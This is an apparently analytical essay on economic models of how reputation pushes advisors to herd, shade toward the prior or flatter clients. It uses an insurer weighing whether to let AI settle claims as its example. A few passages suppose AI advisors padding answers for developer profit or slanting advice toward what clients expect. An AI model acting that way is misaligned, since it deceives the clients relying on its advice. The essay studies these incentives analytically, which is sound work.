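# How reputation pushes advisors, including AI advisors, to follow the consensus or to stand out

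## Advisors, reputations and three possible effects

Employers and clients pay, promote and rehire advisors according to how well informed they seem. Security analysts, management consultants, forecasters and company directors all face this incentive, and since 1990 economists have built mathematical models of how it affects their advice. In some models advisors repeat what everybody expects to hear, in others they exaggerate how much their views differ, and in a few they report what they know. These models are relevant to AI because people now take advice from AI systems, including advice on how much more work to hand over to AI.

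Suppose an insurer already uses AI to sort incoming claims and must decide whether to let it settle them as well. Its managers ask a consulting firm, their own head of operations, an outside actuary and two AI systems from competing developers. The consulting firm wants the next contract, the head of operations wants a promotion, the actuary depends on referrals, and both developers want the insurer to keep its subscription. None of the advisors has any other stake in the answer. Each has some evidence of its own, which the insurer wants to hear.

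Reputation could affect the advisors' answers in three ways. It could make them honestly cautious, because an advisor who will be blamed for her mistakes has a reason to check her evidence and admit how weak it is. It could also lead all five to give the same aggressive advice. If most people in the trade already believe that handing work to AI pays off, "go ahead" is the safest answer for the advisor, however it affects the insurer, and all five can give it even though three of them have evidence against it. Or reputation could reward an advisor for standing out, since a consultant who agrees with the other four is easily forgotten. A government asking whether to speed up its AI programme to stay ahead of a rival faces the same three possibilities.

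An answer that is safe for the advisor may be risky for the client. In a trade that distrusted automation, the same fear of looking foolish would produce five recommendations to wait. So advisors who play safe can give either cautious or aggressive advice, depending on what people believed beforehand.

### The parts every model uses

The models share a small set of parts, which Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, set out in a general form:

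- The state is the fact the advice is about, here whether the software would settle claims well. Nobody knows it when the advisors speak.
- The prior is what everyone believes about the state before any advisor speaks.
- A private signal is an advisor's own evidence about the state, such as a pilot project the consultant once saw fail. Others cannot see it.
- Ability is how accurate an advisor's private signals are. An able advisor is one whose evidence usually points the right way.
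- The evaluator is whoever judges ability. This is often the client, and sometimes a market or a panel of raters.
- Reputation is the evaluator's current belief about an advisor's ability.

The advisor receives a signal and makes a recommendation. Later the evaluator learns the state, compares it with the recommendation and revises the advisor's reputation. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic version, the advisor knows no more about her own ability than the evaluator does, and she cares only about her revised reputation. Her recommendation is cheap talk, meaning a statement that she can make freely and that nobody can verify when she makes it. The consultant who takes a commission from the software vendor is a different case, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call partisan advice. There the distortion comes from a conflict over the decision itself, whereas the advisor in their own model doesn't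 care what the client decides.

The revision follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose the evaluator thinks an advisor equally likely to be able or less able. An able advisor is right 90% of the time and a less able one 50% of the time, no better than a coin. Out of 200 such advisors, 100 of each type, 90 able ones and 50 less able ones will make a correct call. A correct call therefore puts the advisor in a group of 140, of whom 90 are able:

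P(able | right) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%

A wrong call puts her in a group of 60, of whom only 10 are able:

P(able | wrong) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 17%

One correct call raises the advisor's reputation by 14 points, and one wrong call lowers it by 33. After a wrong call, she needs three correct ones in a row to get back above where she started (26%, then 39%, then 54%). This asymmetry alone doesn't show that reputation makes people timid, because wrong calls are rarer than correct ones (30% against 70%) and the two changes average out to zero. An honest advisor's expected reputation after the call is exactly 50%. Reputation can pull her away from honesty only if she knows something that changes her own odds of being right.

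The arithmetic also depends on the evaluator believing that the advisor reported her signal. If he thinks she would have said "go ahead" whatever she had seen, he learns nothing about her from a correct "go ahead", and her reputation stays at 50% whether the software works or not. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this uninformative outcome is always possible in their model. When nobody learns anything from advice, the advisor is indifferent about what to say, so she has no reason to start being informative.

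### The hope that reputation keeps people honest

Before economists treated reputation as a source of distortion, some treated it as a remedy for slacking. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the market for managers disciplines those who run a large company, even when its shareholders have spread their money over many firms and watch none of them closely. Each year a manager earns what the market expects him to contribute, and each year's result shifts that expectation. Suppose half of any surprise goes into the next year's estimate. A manager who slacks and delivers $1,000 less than expected then loses $500 of pay the next year, $250 the year after, $125 after that, and so on, for a total of $1,000. A different fraction would change only how fast he repays it. Fama called this full "ex post settling up", and where it holds the manager gains nothing by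 slacking.

Fama acknowledged that this holds only under certain conditions. The market must be unsure of the manager's talents and keep learning about them from his results, it must interpret those results rationally, and the eventual change in pay must be large enough to matter. His worked example also assumes an interest rate of zero and a career long enough for the full penalty to show up in the manager's pay, so a manager close to retirement escapes part of it. Fama noted that the effect on pay can also be too large. For example, the quality of one article can change a young economist's market value by more than it changes the article's value to any publisher.

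Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) gave the standard account of career concerns, the wish to raise one's reputation because future pay or work depends on it. The argument dates from 1982. Nobody knows exactly how able a person is, and employers learn about it from performance. The person therefore has a reason to make today's performance look better through actions employers cannot observe, most simply by working harder. Employers who understand this expect the extra effort and discount for it, but the person must still supply it or he will look less able than he is. Holmström concluded that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how closely the person's return on his own reputation lines up with the firm's financial return. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrected mathematical errors in the article and found its results qualitatively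 unchanged.

Advice is a hard case for the optimistic view. A manager who slacks lowers his measured output, and the market can penalize him for it. An advisor who withholds her evidence may not lower anything that anyone measures, and if the evidence points to an unlikely answer, withholding it may even improve her record. Ottaviani and Sørensen trace their line of models to a later part of Holmström's article, where a manager's ability is the precision of his information about an investment rather than his output.

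### Following the prior, following other advisors, and learning from them

Reputational herding means following the prior or the consensus, against one's own signal, in order to look competent. Its opposite, anti-herding, means moving further from the prior or the consensus than one's signal warrants. The prior and the consensus are easy to confuse because they often coincide. An advisor can follow the prior even if there are no other advisors, because she only needs to know what the client already believes. The consensus is the recommendation that most other advisors give, so to follow it she must know what they have said or at least be able to guess what they will say.

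A model can separate copying others from leaning towards the likelier outcome. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) works through the field's founding paper, by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), using a project that is equally likely to succeed or fail. A single manager follows his own signal. If a second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and success and failure are again equally likely. The second manager still copies the first, because able managers are assumed to tend to receive the same signal, which makes agreement a sign of ability.

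If the insurer questions its five advisors separately, before any of them has heard the others, it removes much of the opportunity to copy. Separate questioning does not change the prior, which each advisor already has.

Apart from reputation, people also copy one another because other people's choices are evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. The prior slightly favours A, 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of the hundred have private signals in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that signal, which cancels out her own equally good one, so she follows the prior and goes to A. She would have gone to A whichever signal she had, so her choice reveals nothing about it. The third person is therefore in the same position and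 also goes to A. All hundred end up at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this an informational cascade, the point at which a person who has seen what others did does best to follow them regardless of her own information. In the simplest version of their model, people in a queue each receive a private signal and then adopt or reject something, tossing a coin when undecided. If the first two choose alike, the third follows them whatever her signal, and so does everyone behind her. If the first two split, the third decides as if she were first. When each signal is right 70% of the time, which is also the accuracy of an advisor drawn at random from the worked example above, by their formula the queue ends up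 in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time, however long it grows, whereas a hundred such signals pooled together would almost never mislead.

To a client, a cascade and reputational herding can look identical, because in both cases several advisors in a row say "go ahead". They differ in what the advisor believes. In a cascade, the fourth advisor has weighed the three earlier recommendations and concluded, correctly given what she can see, that "go ahead" is the better bet. She would do the same with her own money and nobody watching, whereas a reputational herder might well act on her own evidence if the money were hers. Banerjee makes the same distinction, between agents who collect the full return on their choice and agents who are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right. He adds that the two explanations are compatible, and a single run of matching recommendations may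 well contain both.

Cascades and reputational herding respond to different remedies. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that cascades are fragile because they rest on the evidence of their first few members, so a modest amount of new public information can overturn them. The same information may move a reputational herder only if it also changes what she expects the evaluator to think of her.

Advisors sometimes agree without influencing one another. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) excludes from its definition of herding cases where people act alike because a common outside factor affects each of them separately. This may apply to AI advisors, since different developers may draw on much the same text. Convergence here means different AI systems giving the same answer, whatever the cause, so observing it doesn't show whether reputation played any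 part.

AI models have no careers, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that incentive schemes for people work by harnessing self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Any reputational pressure on an AI advisor must therefore come through its developer, its training or its users' choices. Developers adjust their products to keep customers, and *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) warns that an agent trained merely to maximise its developer's profits could pad its answers to charge clients more. Human approval can serve directly as a training signal, and users decide which systems stay in use. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, build a theory on this kind of selection. A human judge picks between two chatbots, only one of which has access to the facts, and each chatbot gains only by being picked. In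 the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the informed chatbot reports the truth, so pressure to look well informed does not always corrupt advice.

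## Why an advisor who wants to look competent says what is expected

Suppose the insurer asks only the outside actuary. She has nobody to copy and no commission to protect, and her one aim is to look well informed. She may still hide her evidence, and Ottaviani and Sørensen work out when she will.

### One advisor, two possible signals

In their model, an advisor's ability t runs from 0 to 1, and the advisor's signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2, which ranges from 50% to 100%. The two types in the earlier worked example, right 90% and 50% of the time, have abilities of 0.8 and 0. If they are equally likely, expected ability, written E, is 0.4, and the actuary's signal is right with probability (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70%.

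Suppose the evaluator takes her at her word. As before, a correct report then takes her reputation to 64% and a wrong one to 17%, whichever way she advised. So she does best to report whichever state she now thinks likelier, and she will report her signal only if it is strong enough to settle that question. Write q for the prior that delegating pays and a for her accuracy, (1 + E)/2. If her signal points against delegating, Bayes' rule gives

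P(pays | signal against) = q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a]

She reports such a signal honestly if this probability is at most one half, which means q(1 − a) ≤ (1 − q)a, or simply q ≤ a. The same reasoning for a favourable signal gives q ≥ 1 − a. Honesty therefore requires

(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2

The advisor can be honest only if her signal is at least as accurate as a guess based on the prior alone. With E = 0.4, her signals are right 70% of the time, so the prior must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. An advisor with expected ability 0.8, whose signals are right 90% of the time, can be honest for any prior from 0.1 to 0.9.

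Now let the trade believe with 80% confidence that delegating pays, and let the actuary's signal point the other way. She lowers her estimate to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. She still thinks delegation will probably work, though she is much less sure than everyone else. Her choice looks like this:

| What she says | Reputation if delegating pays (63% likely) | Reputation if it does not (37% likely) | Expected reputation |
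|---|---|---|---|
| "Delegate" | 64% | 17% | 47% |
| "Don't delegate" (the truth about her signal) | 17% | 64% | 34% |

The 34% is also her own estimate of her ability. Able advisors rarely receive signals that contradict a well-founded prior, so a contrary signal is evidence that an advisor is less able. If she reported the signal, the evaluator would have that evidence too, and she hides it by saying "delegate."

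The evaluator can work all this out too, so economists look for an equilibrium, in which the advisor's way of reporting is best for her given how the evaluator interprets her reports, and he interprets them correctly. Outside the interval, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the only equilibrium is uninformative. Inside it, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. At a prior of 60%, there is an honest equilibrium, an uninformative one, and a mixed one in which an advisor with a contrary signal reports it two times in three. In the laboratory, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani similarly found in *Looking into Crystal Balls* that people reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain.

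How much the client loses depends on how confident it needs to be. Suppose delegation earns an insurer $1 million if it works and costs $3 million if it fails, so the insurer should delegate only when it is at least 75% confident of success. It starts at 80%. An honest actuary's advice would raise that to 90% after a favourable signal and lower it to 63% after a contrary one, so the insurer would delegate in the first case and wait in the second, gaining $380,000 on average. If the actuary always says "delegate", the insurer stays at 80% and always delegates, gaining $200,000 on average. In 38% of cases, the actuary has a contrary signal that would have changed the decision. An insurer that needed only 60% confidence would lose nothing, because it would delegate whatever the actuary had seen.

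On average, the actuary gains nothing by saying what is expected. Before she sees her signal, her expected reputation is 50% whether or not she will report it truthfully, so if she values reputation in proportion to its size, she would lose nothing by committing in advance to tell the truth. She is tempted to misreport only after she receives a contrary signal. Misreporting also makes the insurer's decision worse, and her future employers learn less about her ability.

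### Evidence that comes in degrees

An advisor who can only say yes or no can't shade her answer a little, and a small temptation isn't enough to make her tell a large lie. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore regard full honesty in the two-signal case as an artefact of having only two possible answers. When signals vary continuously, as an estimate of cost savings does, she can tell a small lie.

When signals are continuous, the advisor will be honest only if the truth is her best claim at every signal she might receive. If V(m | s) is the reputation she expects from claiming signal m when she has seen s, then the slope of V in m must be zero at m = s, for every s. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, unless the signal and the outcome together reveal nothing about ability, honesty fails for nearly all priors and nearly all ways of valuing reputation. Where honesty does hold, an arbitrarily small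 change in the prior or in how she values reputation can destroy it.

In the main examples of *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), the advisor lies toward the prior. Suppose the trade expects the software to save 10% of costs, with larger and smaller savings less likely the further they are from 10%. The actuary's evidence points to 20%. If that evidence deserves the same weight as the prior, her best guess is 15%. The evaluator will later compare the signal she claimed with the actual saving, and a well-informed advisor's signal would have been close to that saving. She therefore claims that her signal was 15%, her best guess of the actual saving. An evaluator who believes her averages 15% with his own 10% and expects a saving of 12.5%, when her evidence should have taken him to 15%. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive this result for normally distributed evidence, under some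 additional assumptions.

Reputation can also push advisors away from the middle. If the prior leans heavily in one direction, an advisor wants to claim something further in that direction, whatever their signal. Since every advisor wants to do this, the evaluator learns nothing from the claim.

*Professional Advice* also considers evidence of varying strength about a yes-or-no question, a case that shows why strength is so hard to convey. Suppose both answers start out equally likely, and the actuary has evidence that justifies 66% confidence in delegation. If the client believes whatever she claims, the paper's formula for her expected reputation implies that she does best to claim evidence that would justify only 58%. (The odds she claims are the square root of the odds her evidence justifies.) She still wouldn't be honest if the client learned to correct for this, because she would want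 him to end up at 58% and would choose her words to get him there.

So the advisor can't convey a full scale of confidence. In this version of the model, she has at most two distinct messages, which let her say which way her evidence points but not how strong it is. The proof uses the fact that an advisor whose evidence falls exactly on the border between two messages must be indifferent between them. With three messages, the middle one has a border on each side, and the indifference conditions at those two borders contradict each other.

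The advisor can convey even those two messages only if the client is almost undecided. When expected ability is 0.5 and the question has two answers, Ottaviani and Sørensen find informative advice only for priors between about 49.3% and 50.7%. Even the best reputation cannot make advice informative when the prior is below one third or above two thirds. With yes-or-no signals, the same advisor could be honest for any prior between 25% and 75%.

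At a prior of 50.5%, which is within that narrow band, "go ahead" is slightly more attractive to advisors than "don't", so it stays credible only if they reserve it for stronger evidence. In one equilibrium, an advisor whose evidence is mildly favourable says "don't". The client's estimate rises to 67% after "go ahead" and falls to 42% after "don't". The model therefore produces a little contrarian advice, even though it mainly pushes advisors toward the expected answer.

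These figures depend on the assumed form of the evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a related case with three messages, in which the middle one covers evidence ranging from fairly strong against to fairly strong in favour. With normally distributed evidence, an advisor can always report at least whether her signal was above or below the prior mean. This holds however firm the prior is, because a signal can be extreme enough to outweigh the prior. The messages are still coarser than the evidence.

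A better reputation does not always make an advisor more useful to a client. *Professional Advice* compares an advisor with expected ability 0.50 and one with 0.49, at a prior of 50.5%. A "go ahead" from the first raises the client's confidence to 67.058%, while one from the second raises it to 67.072%. A client who acts only above 67.06% would therefore find only the second advisor's advice useful. The gap is far too small to matter in practice, but it disproves the general claim that advisors with better reputations give more informative advice.

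### Clients who take advice at face value

Whether the advice is biased or merely vague depends on the client. A naive client, who assumes that the actuary reports her signal, hears "delegate" and raises his confidence from 80% to 90%. She would have said it whatever her signal, so the true chance is still 80%. If he needs 85% confidence before delegating, her recommendation leads him to delegate when he should not, and he would have done better not to ask. A rational client takes this into account and stays at 80%.

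Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) draw the same contrast in a companion article about professional forecasters. Forecasters shade their forecasts toward the prior mean if the market expects honest ones. If the market correctly anticipates how they forecast, their forecasts are imprecise but not shaded.

An advisor can't fool a rational client on average. Suppose the actuary says "go ahead" whenever her evidence is favourable, whether weak or strong. The client then adopts the average of the beliefs those signals justify, so he is too optimistic when her evidence is weak and too cautious when it is strong, and the errors cancel. He still loses information. Reading her working notes would let him improve on her advice, but nothing already public would.

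Real clients presumably fall somewhere between naive and rational. A naive client's advisors make forecasts that are visibly too close to the consensus, but a rational client's advisors can have an unbiased record and still tell him very little, so checking forecasts for bias can miss the problem.

### Cases where honesty survives

Ottaviani and Sørensen give two special cases in which an advisor with continuous evidence tells the whole truth. In one, her signal is either exactly right or pure noise. For example, an investigator looking for the minute at which somebody altered a claims database has either found it or found nothing, and no minute other than the one her evidence points to has any real chance of being the answer. If she shaded her report toward the expected answer, it would certainly be wrong, so she names the minute she found.

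In the other case, nobody has a prior view. Suppose the question is what time of day the software will make most of its errors, and every hour seems equally likely. There is no expected answer to shift her report toward, so the advisor reports the time her evidence points to. She stops reporting honestly as soon as people think some hours are likelier than others.

It is also easier to get an advisor to share evidence that reflects nothing about her skill. If the actuary holds a contract that she would have received in the post whether or not she was competent, its contents reveal nothing about her ability, and there is an equilibrium in which she reports them and says nothing informative about anything else. But the contract also changes what everyone expects, which changes what she can gain by slanting her judgment. Once she gives her judgment as well, she may no longer report the contract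 honestly.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an advisor who cares about both her reputation and the client's accuracy will still shade her advice. In their model, the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the error. If she starts from complete honesty and shades her report by a small amount d, accuracy falls in proportion to d² while her reputation gains in proportion to d, so she benefits from shading when d is small enough. They conjecture that more weight on accuracy lets her convey finer distinctions, but some information is lost as long as reputation has any weight. In principle, the client could pay her an amount that exactly offsets the reputational incentive attached to each report, provided the reports are verifiable enough to write into a contract.

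### Shading toward the client's own beliefs

So far everyone has shared the same prior, but clients often disagree. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) applies the same logic to news outlets whose customers hold different beliefs. A reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will rate it higher when its reports match what he already thought. This is reasonable, because good newspapers are usually right and he thinks he knows what is right. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore slants its reports toward its readers' beliefs.

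Suppose a client is already 80% sure that delegating is right and assumes the actuary reports her view honestly. Before the outcome is known, the client will rate her 60% likely to be competent if she says "delegate" and 34% if she says "don't". For a client who is only 20% sure, the two ratings are swapped. An advisor who serves both clients has a reason to give them opposite answers from the same evidence.

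An advisor has less to gain by agreeing with the client if the client will later learn the outcome. The actuary with a contrary signal gains about 25 points of reputation by agreeing with the 80% client if he never finds out how delegation turned out, and about 13 if he certainly will. At a prior of 65%, she would be honest if she expected to be checked, but would otherwise still say "delegate". This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction that bias is less severe when consumers receive independent evidence about the truth. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, and they present empirical evidence from news markets consistent with both predictions. In their model, too, bias can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

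An advisor who is afraid of looking alarmist softens or leaves out a warning when her client thinks a piece of software is safe, because the warning would look to him like poor judgment. If she says nothing, he takes her silence as confirmation that the software is safe. She can freely give the same warning to a client who already distrusts the software, and it will improve her standing with him, but he needs it less.

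### Wanting to seem unbiased

In all of these models the client doubts the advisor's competence. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), he doubts her motives instead. The paper's example is a social scientist advising a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on everything else. So she may recommend a policy she believes is mistaken.

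The model has two rounds of advice. In each, two states are equally likely, and the advisor has a signal that is right with some fixed probability. She may be good, meaning she wants exactly what the client wants, or biased, meaning she always wants him to lean the same way. The client can't tell which. After the first round, he sees which state occurred, updates his belief about her, and consults her again on a new question.

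Translate this to the insurer. A biased consultant always wants it to delegate, perhaps because she is close to the vendor. Let half of all consultants be biased, and let signals be right 75% of the time, the accuracy in Morris's own illustrations. When the two rounds matter equally to biased consultants in those illustrations, they say "delegate" every time. If good ones report honestly, Bayes' rule gives

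- 43% that she is good, if she says "delegate" and delegating pays;
- 20%, if she says "delegate" and it does not pay;
- 100%, if she says "wait", whatever happens.

Her reputation fell from 50% to 43% even though she told the truth and delegation worked, because a biased consultant would have said the same thing and been right more often when delegation works. Morris proves that in every informative equilibrium, the suspect message lowers the advisor's reputation and the other message raises it, whether or not the message proves correct. So even a consultant who knew for certain that delegation would work would have a reputational reason to say "wait".

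In Morris's model, the good consultant cares only about the client's decisions, now and later, but she still protects her reputation because she wants him to listen next time. If he is certain she is good, her honest advice to "delegate" in the second round raises his belief that delegating is right from 50% to 75%. If he thinks there is a 50% chance she is good, the same advice raises it only to 58%.

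If the second round matters enough to the unbiased consultant, she says "wait" in the first round even when her evidence favours delegating. That makes "delegate" even more suspect and less persuasive. The biased consultant then gains less by saying it and has more reason to say "wait" too. Eventually everyone's advice is uninformative, and the client learns neither whether to delegate nor whom to trust. The unbiased consultant's stronger wish to be distinguished from biased ones therefore prevents the client from telling them apart. Morris notes that this complete breakdown happens only when the current decision is relatively unimportant compared with later ones.

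Reputation can also help the client in the model. A biased consultant may sometimes tell the truth to protect her reputation, and the client learns something about which type of consultant he has. Morris finds that either benefit, or the harm from the good consultant's lies, can be the largest effect, depending on the parameters. If good consultants stay honest despite the pressure, the client is better off.

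The result depends on what the client suspects and what the consultant can prove. If she can show her evidence afterwards, such as the logs of a pilot project, concern for her reputation can keep her honest. It can also do so if her information is perfect, because the client can then treat any wrong advice as proof of bias. A good consultant who dislikes lying, even when nobody believes her, is also more likely to distinguish herself from the biased ones. And if the client thinks she is equally likely to be biased in either direction, she can report a yes-or-no signal truthfully, because neither answer is more suspect. With finer evidence, however, Morris expects advisors to cluster in the middle to avoid looking like either extreme.

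So an advisor who fears looking self-interested avoids the answer that would serve the interest the client suspects. A consultant with ties to the vendor has a reason to say "wait". The insurer's head of operations has a reason to say "go ahead" if the managers suspect him of protecting his staff. An AI system might be in the consultant's position when asked whether to buy more AI, if its developer stands to gain from the purchase and would lose customers by seeming to push for it.

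In a trade that favours delegation, the consultant's fear of looking incompetent pushes her to say "go ahead", while her fear of looking bought pushes her to say "wait". Which fear is stronger depends on whether the client doubts her skill or her motives more. If she is known for pessimism, both fears push her to say "go ahead". The client suspects that she always advises against new technology, so a warning makes her look both mistaken and biased. In Morris's model, the suspicion of bias grows even if the warning turns out to be right.

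## Copying other advisors

The actuary in the last section could play it safe only by following the trade's beliefs. When advisors speak in turn, the later ones also hear what the earlier ones recommended. If their own evidence points to a different recommendation, they must decide whether to say so.

### Sharing the blame

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who ignore their own substantive evidence and copy other managers' investments. This is wasteful for society, but it can be rational for a manager who worries about her reputation in the labour market. Scharfstein and Stein applied the idea to corporate investment, stock markets and decisions inside firms.

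Suppose the managers of two insurers decide, one after the other, whether to buy the same claims software, which will either work for both insurers or fail for both. The first manager to decide is the leader and the second is the follower. Like the actuary, each manager has a private signal and no stake except her reputation, but the follower also sees the leader's decision before making her own.

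The result depends on the assumption that able managers tend to be wrong together when something unforeseeable ruins the project, because they all see part of the same real evidence. Less able managers respond to noise, which is different for each of them. A manager who is wrong along with others may therefore be able but unlucky, while one who is wrong alone was probably responding to noise. Moreno de Barreda describes this motive for copying as sharing the blame.

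To put numbers on this, keep the two types from before, right 90% and 50% of the time and equally common. Let the prior be 50%, and take the extreme case in which two able managers always receive the same signal. If the market believes that both managers act on their signals, Bayes' rule moves the follower's reputation from 50% to one of these values:

| | Leader was right | Leader was wrong |
|---|---|---|
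| Follower was right | 66% | 60% |
| Follower was wrong | 7% | 33% |

With independent signals, the follower would end up at 64% if right and 17% if wrong, whatever the leader had done.

Now suppose the leader buys and the follower's signal is unfavourable. The two signals cancel, leaving a 50% chance that the software works. If the follower declines, she will be right or wrong alone, and her reputation will average 33%. If she buys, she will be right or wrong together with the leader, and her reputation will average about 50%, so she buys. A follower with a favourable signal buys too, which means the market learns nothing from her decision and her reputation stays at 50% whether or not the software works.

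Copying costs the follower's employer money. Suppose the software earns an insurer $1 million if it works and costs $1.5 million if it fails, so an insurer should buy only if it is at least 60% confident. The leader's favourable signal justifies 70% confidence, and her purchase earns $250,000 on average. The follower buys too, although she knows the evidence is evenly split, and her purchase loses $250,000 on average.

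### Copying without shared evidence

Scharfstein and Stein believed that their herding results would "fail to go through" unless able managers' signals were correlated. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000), a comment on their 1990 article, Ottaviani and Sørensen traced this to the assumption that able and less able managers are equally likely to receive a favourable signal. Under that assumption, a signal alone gives a manager no information about her ability. If favourable and unfavourable signals are also equally reliable, the prior must be exactly 50%. A follower whose signal is independent of the leader's and points the other way then expects a reputation of 40% whichever way she decides, so any correlation makes copying the better choice.

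If the prior is instead 60% and the signals are still independent, the leader acts on her signal, because 60% lies inside the honest range of 30% to 70% from the last section. If she buys, the chance that the software works rises to 78%, which is outside the range. A follower with an unfavourable signal then puts the chance at 60%. She expects a reputation of 45% if she buys and 36% if she declines, so she buys. If the leader declines, the chance falls to 39% and the follower can still be honest. The follower therefore copies a leader who confirms what the trade already thought, even when their signals are uncorrelated.

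Ottaviani and Sørensen also keep the prior at 50% and let a manager sometimes receive a blank, a signal that tells her nothing. The tie disappears here too, and a follower with an unfavourable signal strictly prefers to copy a leader who buys. If blanks are rare, the follower always copies. If they are common, she buys only when her own signal is favourable, and declines when she receives a blank. Declining after a blank is also a mistake, since the leader's purchase is then her only evidence, and it favours buying.

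Researchers had found that the errors of security analysts are correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that copying could produce this pattern even if the analysts' private signals are independent, so the correlation alone doesn't show that good analysts share information and make the same mistakes.

In a reply with the same title, Scharfstein and Stein (2000) defined herding more strictly, as a follower always ignoring her own information and doing what the leader did. Ottaviani and Sørensen later quoted this definition. The follower in the 60% example doesn't meet it, because she copies the leader only when the leader buys. Ottaviani and Sørensen had already granted that correlation produces a stronger form of herding in the two-signal model. In *Professional Advice*, however, they found the strict form with independent signals, by letting evidence vary in strength. If two advisors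 of expected ability 0.5 start from a prior of 50%, the leader can credibly report which way her evidence points, and her report moves the client to 62.5% or 37.5%. As the last section explained, an advisor of that ability is credible only if the client's belief is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. So the follower repeats the leader's report, whichever way it points.

I think the critics are right on the main point, since a result that requires a prior of exactly 50% is not much use. But correlated evidence still makes herding worse, and in some settings herding occurs only with it.

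One such setting is a market where advisors partly know their own ability. Suppose the follower has private grounds for confidence, while the market still puts the chance that she is able at 50%. With the figures above, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that she will contradict the leader once she privately puts that chance above 60% if signals are independent, or above 67% if two able advisors always see the same thing. An advisor at 63% would therefore contradict the leader only if signals are independent.

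Correlation between able advisors' signals can even lead an advisor to hide proof. Suppose able advisors find conclusive evidence 20% of the time and less able ones 15% of the time, and two able advisors always find the same thing. The leader has endorsed software that will fail, and the follower has found proof that it will. If she contradicts him, the market will later see that she was right, but it will also conclude that they cannot both be able, because able advisors would have agreed. The market's estimate of the probability that she is able falls from 50% to 41%, so she does better to endorse a product that she knows will fail. The pressure is greatest when the leader has a good reputation and able advisors are only slightly better than the rest. If the signals were independent, she would report her proof, and a long enough line of such advisors would eventually find the truth.

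### A queue that stops learning

Suppose advisors speak in turn, each with an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and the client starts out 60% confident that going ahead is right. If the first advisor says "go ahead", the client's confidence rises to 78%, and everyone after her says the same, whatever their own signals. If she says "don't", it falls to 39%, and the next advisor still reports his signal honestly. A "go ahead" from him brings it back to 60%, and the process restarts. A second "don't" lowers it to 22%, and everyone after him says "don't". However long the queue, the client ends up at 78% or 22%, and the queue settles on the wrong answer about 22% of the time.

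None of the advisors is trying to start a herd. Because their signals are independent, what later advisors say doesn't affect an earlier advisor's reputation, so she has no reason to influence them.

In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove a general version in which the state can lie anywhere on a scale and evidence varies in strength. As long as advisors' reports are informative, later advisors' beliefs converge on the truth. But each advisor's evidence has limited strength, so once beliefs are concentrated enough around one answer, no evidence she could receive would make the other side of the scale look likelier. From then on she would report the expected side whatever her evidence, so her report would be uninformative. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, unless the true state is exactly the midpoint of the scale, only a finite number of advisors ever report informatively.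 Their proof assumes that every informative report carries some minimum amount of information. Otherwise, reports could stay informative forever while the information in them shrinks to nothing.

Asking for a finer answer than yes or no doesn't solve the problem in this version of the model, because advisors use at most two messages, as the last section explained. It would work if they were honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the economist Ivo Welch for the point that if each advisor gives a precise figure that takes account of all the earlier ones, the latest figure should contain everybody's evidence.

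In the insurer's own trade, where the prior is 80%, learning never starts. Suppose the insurer asks three advisors, each right 70% of the time, and all three have independent signals against delegating. This would happen about 9% of the time. The table shows how confident the client would be that delegating pays, after hearing each of them:

| Advisors heard | Honest reports | All say "delegate", rational client | All say "delegate", naive client |
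|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Two | 42% | 80% | 96% |
| Three | 24% | 80% | 98% |

The rational client cannot tell that the evidence behind the endorsements justifies only 24% confidence, and the naive client is almost certain. With the stakes from the last section, $1 million to gain and $3 million to lose, both delegate, and in such cases they lose about $2 million on average. Over all cases, the insurer's decision is worth about $500,000 with three honest advisors and $380,000 with one. Three advisors who always say "delegate" add nothing to the value of its decision.

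These three advisors did not copy one another, since each would have said "delegate" even if she had spoken first. But the client sees the same series of endorsements that herding advisors would give in the 60% trade.

In their 2000 comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen observe that reputational herding and informational cascades can each occur without the other, and that advisors' self-interest may sometimes bring out more information. Suppose a project has a 55% prior chance of success, and an investor spending her own money profits whenever that chance is above 25%. She invests whatever her signal, since even an unfavourable one leaves the chance at 34%, so those who decide after her learn nothing from her choice. At the same prior, an advisor who wants to be right would report her signal, and those who decide after her would learn from it.

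### Analysts who win awards

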